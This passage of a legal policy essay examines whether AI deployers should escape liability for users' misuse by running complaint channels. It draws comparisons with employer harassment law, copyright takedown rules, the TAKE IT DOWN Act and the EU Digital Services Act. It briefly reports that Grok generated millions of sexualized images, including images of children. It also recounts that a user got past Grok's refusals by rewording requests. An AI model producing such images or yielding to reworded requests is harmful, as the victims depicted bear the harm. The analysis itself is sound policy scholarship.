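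Ryb found at least ten rulings from 2024 in which courts granted or upheld judgment for an employer under the defense without a trial. She acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive data on how often the defense succeeds, and ten rulings are weak evidence of that without a count of the employers that tried it and failed. Her claim that courts do not consider whether policies are effective is too strong. The Sixth Circuit did in Clark, and the Seventh Circuit did in the cases about the Milwaukee Burger King and the Racine pancake restaurant. More accurately, courts consider effectiveness unevenly, and often only when an employee has evidence of earlier failures.

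### The case for the defense

The justices had good reasons to reward complaint procedures. A company can't stop harassment it doesn't know about, and a lawsuit usually comes too late to stop it. The final order in Faragher's case came more than eight years after she resigned, while the flooring company in Barrett acted within a week.

Employers responded to the incentive. Ryb writes that demand for training rose sharply after 1998, and cites an estimate that as many as 98 percent of American employers now have a sexual harassment policy. The defense was not the only cause, since employers were already offering such training in the 1980s and have other reasons to avoid scandals. But a victim is better off with an imperfect procedure than with none, provided she does not lose her rights because she mistrusts it.

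A company's complaint procedure can also help employees whose claims would fail in court. Title VII covers only harassment that is severe or pervasive, but many company policies prohibit sexual jokes and comments about a colleague's looks. An employee who reports these early may get them stopped without hiring a lawyer or proving anything in court. Ryb thinks these broad rules distort the law and worries that men will respond by avoiding female colleagues. The legal scholar Richard Thompson Ford, whom she cites as a supporter of the defense, also worries about excessive policing of the workplace. He argues that employers can't be expected to prevent or punish "every ill-considered comment, unwelcome pass, or off-color joke."

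The alternatives also have drawbacks. Zhou acknowledges the concern that strictly liable employers would monitor their staff too closely and fire people on weak evidence. If courts instead required every victim to prove negligence, victims would lose the advantage they have under the present rule, which requires the employer to prove that it took care.

These arguments support encouraging complaint systems more strongly than they support letting a good system defeat the entire claim. If a good system only reduced damages, an employer would still save money by finding harassment early, although its incentive would be smaller. The arguments also don't justify rejecting a victim's reasons for silence without a trial. The incentive to build a good procedure depends on courts being able to tell it from a bad one, and courts often don't look closely enough.

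### What would carry over to AI deployers

Judges would probably defer to deployers at least as readily as they have to employers. A judge can imagine why a secretary might not trust the chief clerk, but few judges have seen a deployer's review queue or know how its staff choose which reports to read first. Edelman and her colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to assess what they could not observe, which includes most of a deployer's safety work. A deployer could describe its classifiers, review teams and written rules in detail, and the victim would have no coworkers to testify that none of it worked. To avoid this, a statute could require the deployer to prove what it did with a sample of real reports.

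Deployers would also have the incentive to discourage complaints that Sherwyn and his colleagues identified. The basic AI defense does not require the victim to complain, but a deployer would still benefit from her silence, because a report would end its claim that it did not know about the misuse. If lawmakers added a duty to complain, the deployer could also use her silence to argue that she had failed in that duty. A company could discourage reports without anyone deciding to, by putting off fixing a reporting form that few people find.

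Courts should therefore be careful about inferring from a small number of reports that an AI system's users harmed few people. *The Perils of Ignoring Supervisor Misconduct* (Risk Management, 2019) advises employers that, after Minarsky, a lack of complaints does not show a lack of harassment. If users of a chatbot harmed 1,000 people in a year and victims came forward as often as harassed employees do, about 700 would never contact the deployer. The real number would probably be higher, because many victims would not know which company to contact.

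The largest difference between employees and people like Anna is that employees risk retaliation at work. With no job at stake, Anna may be more willing to complain than an employee, once she knows where to write. If she hesitates, it will probably be because she fears Mark. Judges in employment cases have given physical fear surprisingly little weight, even in Walton, which involved a gun. If judges in AI cases reasoned the same way, they would dismiss the best excuse a stalking victim is likely to have for not complaining.

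Someone outside the company also has far less reason to know that the channel exists. Minarsky signed her employer's policy on her first day, and the plaintiff in Shaw signed a form acknowledging that she had received hers. Judges rely on such signatures when they treat an employee's failure to report as a choice. Anna has signed nothing, and a deployer can't fix this by notifying its users, because the people those users harm may not be users themselves.

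The same problem affects timing. In employment cases, courts usually count the delay from the first incidents, when the employee already knows who employs the harasser. Anna might receive messages for six months before she learns that a chatbot wrote them, and under the rulings in Walton and Pinkerton, her complaint would already be late when she found out. Any time limit would have to start when she had good reason to know which company to contact.

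Anna would also struggle to produce the evidence that courts require of an employee who was too afraid to complain. Minarsky knew from her colleagues that a reprimand had not stopped Yadlosky, but Anna has no colleagues at the deployer to ask. A rule like the one in Leopold would therefore be harder on her than on an employee, even though the deployer would formally have to prove that her silence was unreasonable.

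Ryb's objection to private justice applies less directly to AI misuse, because most claims over it are ordinary tort claims, not civil rights claims. But lawsuits also make facts public. Jane Doe's case against OpenAI could reveal what happened to the report she sent in November 2025. If a complete defense let courts dismiss such cases because the company had a form and a written procedure, other victims might never learn whether anyone was reading the reports.

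If lawmakers want victims of AI misuse to have some duty to complain, California's rule for employers is a better model than the federal one. Suppose Anna learns in the sixth month which chatbot Mark is using, and waits until the eighth to report him. The deployer could ask a court to deduct the harm of those last two months, but not of the first six. Even that deduction could be hard to justify, because Mark might have switched to another chatbot as soon as the deployer closed his account.

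## How notice-and-removal rules have worked online

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gave online services a defense based on reporting and response in October 1998, four months after Faragher and Ellerth gave employers one. Under the act, a service doesn't have to pay damages for its users' copyright infringement if it removes material on request and closes the accounts of repeat offenders. Later American and European laws applied notice-and-removal rules to other content, so there is now some evidence of how such rules work.

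### The copyright safe harbor

Suppose a photographer finds that a stranger has posted her picture on a website that hosts users' posts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains the procedure, which takes its name from the section of the law that contains it:

1. The photographer sends a notice to the website's registered agent. She identifies the picture and where it appears, states in good faith that she did not authorize its use, and declares under penalty of perjury that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner.
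2. The website "expeditiously" removes the picture. The law sets no deadline, but larger services generally have to act faster than small ones.
3. The website tells the user who posted it.
4. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake. He has to give his name and address and accept that a federal court can hear a case against him.
5. The website restores the picture 10 to 14 business days later, unless the photographer says that she has sued.

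Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice or a counter-notice can owe damages. The photographer can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to find out who posted the picture.

The website must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances." It does not have to search for infringement, but it loses its protection if it leaves up material that it knows is infringing, or that is obviously infringing from facts it is aware of. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that courts have held that only knowledge of specific infringing material counts. The safe harbor is therefore more lenient than the "should have known" test for coworker harassment.

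Anna could use this procedure only if she owned a copyright. If Mark posted a selfie she had taken, she could demand its removal, but she probably could not if he had taken the photograph.

### How Cox lost the safe harbor

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of Americans. It does not store its customers' files, so it has nothing to take down, but it still needed a policy on repeat infringers to use the safe harbor. Its policy had thirteen steps. Cox ignored the first notice about a customer and sent warning emails after the next six. After the eighth and ninth, it blocked the customer's access until he clicked an acknowledgment. After the tenth, eleventh and twelfth, he had to call a technician to restore service. Cox considered closing the account only after the thirteenth. It also counted no more than one notice per customer per day and reset each customer's total every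 six months.

The music publisher BMG sued Cox over infringement by Cox's customers, and the Fourth Circuit described how Cox had applied this policy in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018). BMG's agent had sent Cox millions of notices, which Cox deleted unread because it objected to the settlement offers they contained. Until September 2012, Cox reopened every account it closed for infringement. One manager explained that this let Cox "collect a few extra weeks of payments," and an email summed up the practice as "DMCA = reactivate."

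Cox then told a new employee, "we now terminate, for real." But account closures fell from about 15 a month to fewer than one. Over the next two years, Cox issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions and closed 21 accounts, at least 17 of them for unpaid bills or heavy use of bandwidth. A manager spared one customer who had already received a final warning, noting that the customer paid more than $400 a month.

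Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" meant someone whom a court had repeatedly found liable. The judges rejected this and held that Cox had lost the safe harbor because it had not carried out its own policy in any meaningful way. Cox had the burden of proof and could not point to a single customer whose account it had closed after a final warning.

In Barrett, the same court had called a distributed anti-harassment policy "compelling proof" of reasonable care. It examined Cox's actual practices much more closely, partly because BMG had obtained Cox's internal emails. Anna would need similar evidence to show that a deployer ignored its own rules.

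BMG had also won $25 million from a jury, but the Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that they could find Cox liable if it "should have known" of the infringement. The Fourth Circuit held that a company is liable only if it knew of the infringement or was willfully blind to it.

### The Supreme Court's decision in Cox v. Sony

Sony and other music companies brought a second case against Cox, over infringement that took place in 2013 and 2014. Their agent had sent Cox 163,148 notices. During that time, Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

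In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable on this ground only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service had no other substantial use. A provider is not liable merely because it kept serving particular customers it knew were infringing.

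Cox's thirteen-step policy had been too weak to earn the safe harbor, but it helped the company in this case. Thomas cited its warnings, suspensions and account closures as signs that Cox had discouraged infringement.

Sony objected that the safe harbor would be pointless if providers were not otherwise liable for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the DMCA only created defenses and did not make anyone liable. The statute expressly provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against a company's other defenses.

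Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete. She wrote that under the new rule, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who said a more scrupulous competitor had cut him off for piracy. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer do anything for companies like Cox.

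### What Cox means for deployers

The decision confirms that the value of a safe harbor depends on how much liability it removes. If a state's courts held that deployers were not liable to people like Anna, a law excusing deployers that closed abusive accounts would give them little reason to close any. Legislators who want the accounts closed would have to create the liability too, or require the closures. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress could take the second approach in copyright by making some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory.

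Some companies still have reason to comply voluntarily. Ochoa expects that websites hosting users' files will keep removing material, because they could still be directly or vicariously liable for infringement, and neither kind of liability depends on intent.

Cox does not settle whether Mark's deployer would be liable to Anna. The majority was interpreting the Copyright Act, which does not say when one party is liable for another's infringement, and it was reluctant to extend liability that earlier judges had created. A state court applying negligence law has no such statute to interpret and does not have to find that the deployer intended harm. Trademark law also still has a knowledge-and-response standard. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa predicts that defendants will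 use Cox to attack that rule.

An AI deployer can also know much more about misuse than Cox did. Cox could not tell from three notices about a family's internet connection whether the parents, the children or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password had downloaded the songs. Sotomayor's opinion depended on this gap in Cox's knowledge. She accepted that a company can count as intending harm if it knows the harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. A deployer usually knows which account made a request and may have the whole conversation. If it confirmed Anna's report and went on serving Mark, it might even be liable for aiding him under Sotomayor's test, though only two justices adopted it.

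AI companies have already benefited from Cox in copyright cases. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by chatbot users (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)). The publishers had agreed to drop these claims, but the judge also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new ones of this type against Microsoft. The image generator Midjourney has asked a court to reject a similar claim by film studios, arguing that there is no evidence it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)). Because these rulings and arguments concern liability for users' infringement, they do not settle whether a company itself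 infringes copyright when its model produces the copy.

### Faulty notices and ignored reports

The copyright system gets a lot of material removed, including some that should have stayed up. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of about 1,800 removal requests from more than 108 million sent over six months. Almost all had gone to Google's search engine, and most came from automated systems. In 4.2 percent, the targeted material plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests across the whole set. Another 28.4 percent were of questionable validity, for example because the sender had described the material poorly or the use might have been lawful.

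Companies told the researchers that users rarely sent counter-notices, so the procedure probably does not correct most of these mistakes. Even users who think they are in the right may not want to give a film studio their address and risk a lawsuit. The service, meanwhile, can lose its protection from liability if it leaves infringing material up, but it seldom faces consequences for removing lawful material.

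Mass-produced copyright notices are a poor guide to how often people like Anna would be wrong, because few victims of harassment would send thousands of reports. The study is better evidence of what companies do when a statute rewards removal. If a deployer could escape liability by closing any account that drew a complaint, Mark could probably get Anna's account closed as easily as she could get his closed.

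Platforms sometimes fail to act on reports. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues created 50 nude images of people who do not exist and posted them on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

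The most likely explanation is that X could lose its safe harbor by ignoring a copyright notice, whereas no federal law at the time required it to act on the other reports. But the researchers could not see how X made its decisions. The copyright form asks for a sworn statement, which may have made those reports more credible, and a reviewer might have doubted that an invented woman was a real victim. The audit also covered only one platform. Still, the difference between 25 removals and none is unlikely to be due to chance, and victims who had not taken the picture themselves could not honestly use the faster copyright route.

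### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Congress created a separate removal procedure for victims of nonconsensual intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of an identifiable person, including realistic AI-made fakes. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

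The victim, or someone acting for her, has to sign the request, help the platform find the image, and state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. She does not need to own the copyright or swear an oath. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, and it protects platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if the image is lawful. Free-speech groups have warned that people will use the process to suppress legal pornography, journalism and political satire. Platforms have 48 hours to decide and face no penalty for removing too much, so they will usually remove the image.

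The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule and can seek civil penalties. Victims cannot sue under the rule, so if a platform ignores a victim's request, enforcement depends on whether the FTC considers that case, or the platform's general conduct, worth pursuing.

The rule covers websites and apps that serve the public and "primarily" provide a forum for user content, as well as services that regularly publish, host or make available intimate images that people did not agree to share. Email services and internet access providers are exempt. X is plainly a forum, so the rule applies to images posted there by Grok, the chatbot of X's sister business xAI. An image generator with a public gallery might be one too. But a generator that shows each picture only to the person who requested it does not look like a forum, and neither does a general-purpose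 chatbot. An app whose main business is undressing people in photographs might fall under the second category if a court decided that producing an image for one customer counts as making it available.

If Mark used such an app to make a fake nude of Anna and posted it on a social network, she could get the post removed within two days, but he could then use the app to make another. Minnesota's law, described earlier, targets the app itself. Neither law would help her with the messages and the false clinical report, because those are text.

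### Articles 6 and 16 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act separates the safe harbor from the duty to run a reporting system, which American copyright law combines. Under Article 6, a company that stores content for its users is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about or that it removes promptly after finding out. In a suit for damages, a company also counts as knowing if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Article 16 requires every such company, whether or not it wants the safe harbor, to provide an accessible electronic way for anyone to report illegal content. The company must acknowledge reports, decide on them in a timely and careful way, and tell the person who reported what it decided.

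Under Article 16, a report gives the company actual knowledge for the purposes of Article 6 only if a diligent company could recognize the content as illegal without a detailed legal examination. A death threat would usually meet that test, but a false statement about a business dispute might not, because the company would have to investigate who was telling the truth.

| | Section 512 (websites that host content) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Digital Services Act |
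|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Copyright owners and their agents | The person shown, or someone acting for her | Anyone |
| Time to act | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | "Expeditiously," to keep the safe harbor |
| What the person who posted it can do | Send a counter-notice | Nothing under the Act | Get the reasons and, on larger platforms, file an internal complaint |
| What a company risks by ignoring reports | The safe harbor | Penalties sought by the FTC | The safe harbor for that content, and fines of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover |

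Europe's approach would avoid the difficulty that Cox exposed. A company has to run a complaint channel even if no court would hold it liable for what its users do, and a regulator can penalize the company for a bad channel before anyone gets hurt. The Act also lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a company breaching its duties. Anna might not qualify, because she does not use the deployer's service.

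The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts a safe harbor (Article 6) and requires them to let people report illegal content (Article 16), but both rules concern stored content that users provide. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, report a scholarly consensus that chatbots do not qualify for Article 6, since users ask for information in their prompts and can hardly be said to provide the answers. On that view, deployers lose the safe harbor. Victims may be worse off too, because a private chat might also fall outside Article 16. A chat that a user publishes through a shared link looks more like ordinary hosted content.

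### Why removal fits AI output poorly

All these rules assume that the harmful material is in one place. When a platform deletes a post, people can no longer see that copy, and software can recognize and block exact duplicates. A model generates each answer when somebody asks, so it contains no stored answer for the deployer to remove. It can later produce the same accusation in different words.

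One answer to this is to change the model. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that liability should push AI companies to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after it has broken the law. They acknowledge that retraining can be expensive, especially for large models. Retraining makes most sense when the fault comes from the model's training. In 2023, for example, nobody needed to trick ChatGPT into falsely describing Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower.

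Retraining would do much less for Anna, because Mark supplied her name and the lies he wanted told about her. A model trained without any mention of Anna could still use its ability to write like a clinician to produce the report. To prevent that by retraining, the developer would have to make the model worse at writing clinical reports or better at recognizing malicious requests, which are hard to recognize when the user hides his purpose.

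Removal does not work once a company has published a model for anyone to download. Microsoft released WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and soon deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared it, and its open-source license did not let Microsoft withdraw their permission to use it, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*. They propose licenses that a developer could later restrict or revoke, with notice passed down to everyone who had received the model. A business would probably comply to avoid being sued, but a stalker running the model on his own computer would have little reason to.

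### Notice and blocking

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) proposes "notice and blocking" as an alternative to removal for false statements by chatbots. A person who discovers that a chatbot is making a specific false accusation about him would tell the company, which would then have to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from repeating it. The proposal follows from American defamation law, which requires public officials and public figures to prove that a defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A company does not ordinarily know what its chatbot will say about a particular mayor. Once the mayor has sent the company the accusation and evidence that it is false, the company can no longer claim ignorance if it does nothing.

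In a 2009 case about search results that linked a training company with the word "scam," an English judge ruled that Google was not liable for the extracts it displayed, even after the company complained, because it was not their publisher. One of his reasons was that Google could block a web address but had no simple way to keep the words from appearing again. Binns and Edwards see the same difficulty with chatbots but doubt that courts would now follow the decision. An Australian court rejected the judge's reasoning on the ground that search engines work exactly as their owners intend. The English Court of Appeal later held that Google could become the publisher of readers' comments on a blog it hosted if it left them up after a complaint.

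The simplest way to stop a chatbot from making an accusation against someone is to block that person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. This method is effective, but it also stops the chatbot from giving accurate information about the person or anyone else with the same name. For example, a student could not have used ChatGPT to summarize one of Turley's articles.

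A narrower filter would look for the name together with the accusation. It would have to recognize "took bribes," "was convicted of corruption" and the same claim in Indonesian, while allowing the true statement that Hood exposed the bribery. It could still miss the accusation if a user asked about "the whistleblower who became a mayor" and the answer didn't name him. Suppose 10,000 people ask about Hood in a year and the chatbot accuses him in 5 percent of its answers. A filter that catches 95 percent of the accusations would reduce the number of people who read the false accusation from 500 to 25. The company would still be in breach of a rule that the accusation must never reappear, but it might well have done enough under Volokh's standard of reasonable steps.

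The company would also have to decide whom to believe. A politician who really had taken bribes could send the same kind of notice as Hood, and the company's safest course would be to block the claim either way. Requiring documents or a court judgment would stop some false notices, but victims would have to wait while they gathered the proof. Binns and Edwards see more promise in people's rights under European data protection law to have inaccurate information about them corrected or erased, although researchers are still working out how to do this inside a model.

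Blocking works best when the people asking are just curious and have no reason to get around the filter. A deployer could refuse to write any psychiatric report that included Anna's name, but Mark could ask for one about "Patient A" and type her name in himself.

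## Harm done before the first report

Misuse has usually hurt at least one person by the time someone complains and the deployer starts removing or blocking harmful output. Joanna Grossman raised this objection about employers in *The First Bite Is Free* (University of Pittsburgh Law Review, 2000). The title refers to an old rule that made a dog's owner liable for a bite only if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Owners often found that out when the dog first bit someone, and that victim got nothing. Grossman argued that courts were giving employers a similar free bite by letting those with a policy and a good response escape liability for harassment that happened before the complaint.

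Many states have since passed laws that make owners pay for the first bite. Under the basic AI defense, by contrast, if the deployer closed Mark's account on the day Anna wrote and had no earlier reason to know about him, it would owe her nothing for the hundreds of messages he had already sent.

### A worked example

Suppose users of an image service harm people in 500 incidents a year, and each incident does $20,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The deployer could spend $4 million a year on safeguards, such as better filters and more testing. These would cut incidents to 200 a year and so prevent $6 million of harm, which is more than the safeguards cost.

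Under strict liability, the deployer pays victims $10 million if it doesn't buy the safeguards. If it buys the safeguards, it pays $4 million for them and $4 million to the remaining victims, saving $2 million. A negligence rule also gives it a reason to buy them, if courts treat the safeguards as reasonable care. The deployer would owe at least $6 million without them, for the 300 incidents they would have prevented. If it bought them, it would owe victims nothing, and the 200 remaining victims would bear their own losses.

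Now suppose that the deployer is liable only for incidents that follow a report it ignored, and that there are 50 of these a year. It could owe $1 million for them. A response team costing $300,000 would prevent all 50, so the deployer would no longer be liable for anything. The team is worth its cost, but the deployer then has no financial reason to buy the safeguards, and the other 450 incidents cause victims $9 million of harm.

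The result depends on how many incidents follow a report. The table assumes that the team always costs $300,000 and stops every incident that follows a report, and that the safeguards prevent 60 percent of incidents whether or not a report came first. Total cost includes the harm to victims.

| Incidents that follow a report | Harm to victims with the team alone | Total cost with the team alone | Total cost with the team and the safeguards |
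|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (10 percent) | $9 million | $9.3 million | $7.9 million |
| 125 (25 percent) | $7.5 million | $7.8 million | $7.3 million |
| 250 (50 percent) | $5 million | $5.3 million | $6.3 million |
| 400 (80 percent) | $2 million | $2.3 million | $5.1 million |

The deployer would choose the team alone in every row, because it does not pay for the harm that remains. When fewer than about a third of incidents follow a report, that choice is bad for the public, since the safeguards would prevent more harm than they cost. Above a third, the team alone prevents so much harm that the safeguards are no longer worth $4 million. If the team's cost rose in proportion to the number of reports, the threshold would be nearly half.

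Probably only a small share of the harm from AI misuse happens after the first report. If Mark sends Anna 300 messages and she reports him after the thirtieth, a quick response can stop 90 percent of them. But if only three in ten victims reported their stalkers that early, roughly the proportion of harassed employees who tell anyone in authority, 27 percent of all the messages would come after a report. The share is even lower when each user does harm only once. If 300 boys each make one fake nude of a classmate and send it around their school, reporting them may not prevent any of the harm.

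### What broader liability would cost

Lawmakers could restore the incentive by making prevention part of the defense, as it is for employers. A deployer with a good response team but no safeguards would then fail to qualify. But courts would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, and they could get it wrong. Suppose a jury, faced with a terrible injury, thinks a careful company would have spent $7 million on safeguards instead of $4 million and had only 100 incidents. The extra $3 million would prevent only $2 million of harm. A company might still spend it, because with the $4 million safeguards it would have to pay $4 million for all 200 incidents that still occurred.

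Strict liability avoids this problem because the court does not have to assess the safeguards. Sarel explains in *Restraining ChatGPT* that economists also compare liability rules by their effect on how much of a risky activity companies undertake and how much they try to learn about its risks. A company that pays only after ignoring a report has little reason to look for dangers before a launch or to drop features that do more harm than good, whereas one that pays for every incident has a reason to do both.

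But strict liability can force useful services to close. Suppose the image service earns $6 million a year before these costs, and its users get $20 million of value beyond what they pay. Under negligence, the company buys the $4 million safeguards and stays open. Under strict liability, the safeguards, the team and payments to the remaining victims cost it $7.9 million, so it closes, even though the service was worth far more to the public than the harm it did.

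A company could also stay in business but refuse too many requests. It pays damages if it wrongly agrees to edit a photograph but loses little if it wrongly refuses, so it might stop editing pictures of people altogether, even for someone who only wants to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph. Sarel expects a related distortion when legislators tie liability to regulation, because companies may do more than the regulation requires just to avoid being sued.

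These drawbacks matter more for some features than for others. A filter that blocks violent writing affects many novelists, but few people have a good reason to make a nude image from a stranger's photograph.

### The Grok images

On December 29, 2025, xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, a one-click tool for editing photographs, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. Many people on the social network X asked Grok's account there to undress women and children in pictures, and the account posted the results publicly. Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, drew attention to the tool on December 31 by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days from then to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

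There are two main estimates of how many were sexualized. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million images sexualized women. The campaign group CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and included men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in all.

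CCDH's definition covered swimwear, and the group did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so its figure is not a count of victims. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even 19,000 images would be too many for any complaint desk to handle one report at a time.

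On January 8, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it said it would stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards, and that its separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Material already posted was also hard to remove, and on January 15 people could still view 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

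The first restriction came ten days after launch, which a deployer's lawyers might call prompt, but the problem had been public for several days by then. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) described it on January 5, based on more than 20,000 images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the researcher Genevieve Oh's finding that, around the same time, the account was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. At that rate, a company that took 48 hours to act, the time the TAKE IT DOWN Act now allows for removing an image, would let through about 320,000 more.

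A faster response would still have come too late for many victims. The Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. If xAI had shut the tool down within an hour of the AI Forensics report, about a million would already have been online. If a prompt response to that report were a defense, xAI would have escaped liability for all of them.

The alternative is to ask whether xAI should have released the tool as it did. The restrictions it later added suggest it could have blocked many of the requests from the start. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making fixes. But courts can admit the fix as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. In January, a group of attorneys general asked xAI for both response and prevention. They wanted it to remove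 existing material, act against the users responsible, make Grok incapable of producing such images, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*.

### The lawsuits over Grok

Most of the suits concern how xAI designed and promoted Grok. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over the images, against SpaceX, which now includes xAI and X. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, reports that the states accuse the company of promoting a "spicy mode" without proper guardrails and misleading consumers about safety. The company could not rebut either accusation by showing that it had a good complaint channel. Such a channel would not satisfy Minnesota's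 law either, because that law applies whether or not anyone has complained.

Women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations have sued xAI, Grok's maker, in a proposed class action in federal court in California. In July 2026 the judge let them keep their names secret, finding that they reasonably feared harm and retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither ruling decided whether xAI is liable.

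In July a young woman from Wyoming, known as Jane Doe 4, joined another proposed class action in California, which teenagers from Tennessee had started. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), she alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph taken when she was 11. In February xAI sent a tip to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. She says the company attached only the original photograph and did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and for information that would have helped identify him.

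If her account is right, xAI failed even by the standard of a report-based defense, because it knew enough to send a tip and then did not follow up. But even a perfect response to the tip would have come after much of the abuse. A child in her position could not have reported images that her stepfather made without her knowledge.

In July xAI also sued one of its users, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, whom police had arrested on child exploitation charges. The company says he opened accounts under false names and kept rewording his requests until Grok complied. Its terms of service require users to cover its losses from their misuse, so xAI wants Harwood to pay for claims his victims bring against the company. No ruling on the merits had been reported by early December.

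The complaint also lists xAI's enforcement figures for 2026 through mid-July: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the national center and at least 244 arrests. These figures are evidence of a substantial response system, and some of the arrests may have stopped serious abuse. But they don't show how many images users made before xAI acted, or how many a better filter would have prevented. If Grok repeatedly refused Harwood, as xAI says, the refusals might have alerted the company to him sooner.

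Making the user pay is fair in principle, since he chose to do the harm, but it would do little to encourage safeguards because few users could cover a large judgment. It would also be unfair to a victim if the company could escape her claim by blaming a user with no money.

### When the first misuse is a catastrophe

A response system is least useful when a single misuse does enormous harm. If someone uses a chatbot to help build a biological weapon or a computer worm that shuts down hospitals, the deployer may first learn of the misuse from news of the attack, and closing the attacker's account would then achieve almost nothing.

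Deployers may still get a warning in time, because attackers can spend months planning. A company that ignored flagged conversations about a weapon could be liable under a constructive knowledge rule. But a careful attacker might need only a few answers that look like ordinary chemistry or programming. The most important safeguards are those in place before the attacker asks, such as testing whether the model gives dangerous help and training it to refuse.

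Even strict liability might not persuade a company to pay for safeguards, because the company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose misuse of a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, an average of $50 million a year. A company with $2 billion in assets could lose at most $2 billion, so its average loss would be $2 million a year. Safeguards costing $10 million that halved the risk would save the public $25 million a year on average but save the company only $1 million. The gap would be much smaller for a company as large as Google.

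Lawmakers could require companies to carry insurance, and insurers might then insist on safeguards before covering a model. But insurers would have trouble pricing coverage for a type of disaster that has never happened. Regulators can instead require precautions before release, as several AI bills on catastrophic harm would.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy, as people did with Microsoft's WizardLM 2. They can then run it where the developer cannot see requests or close accounts.

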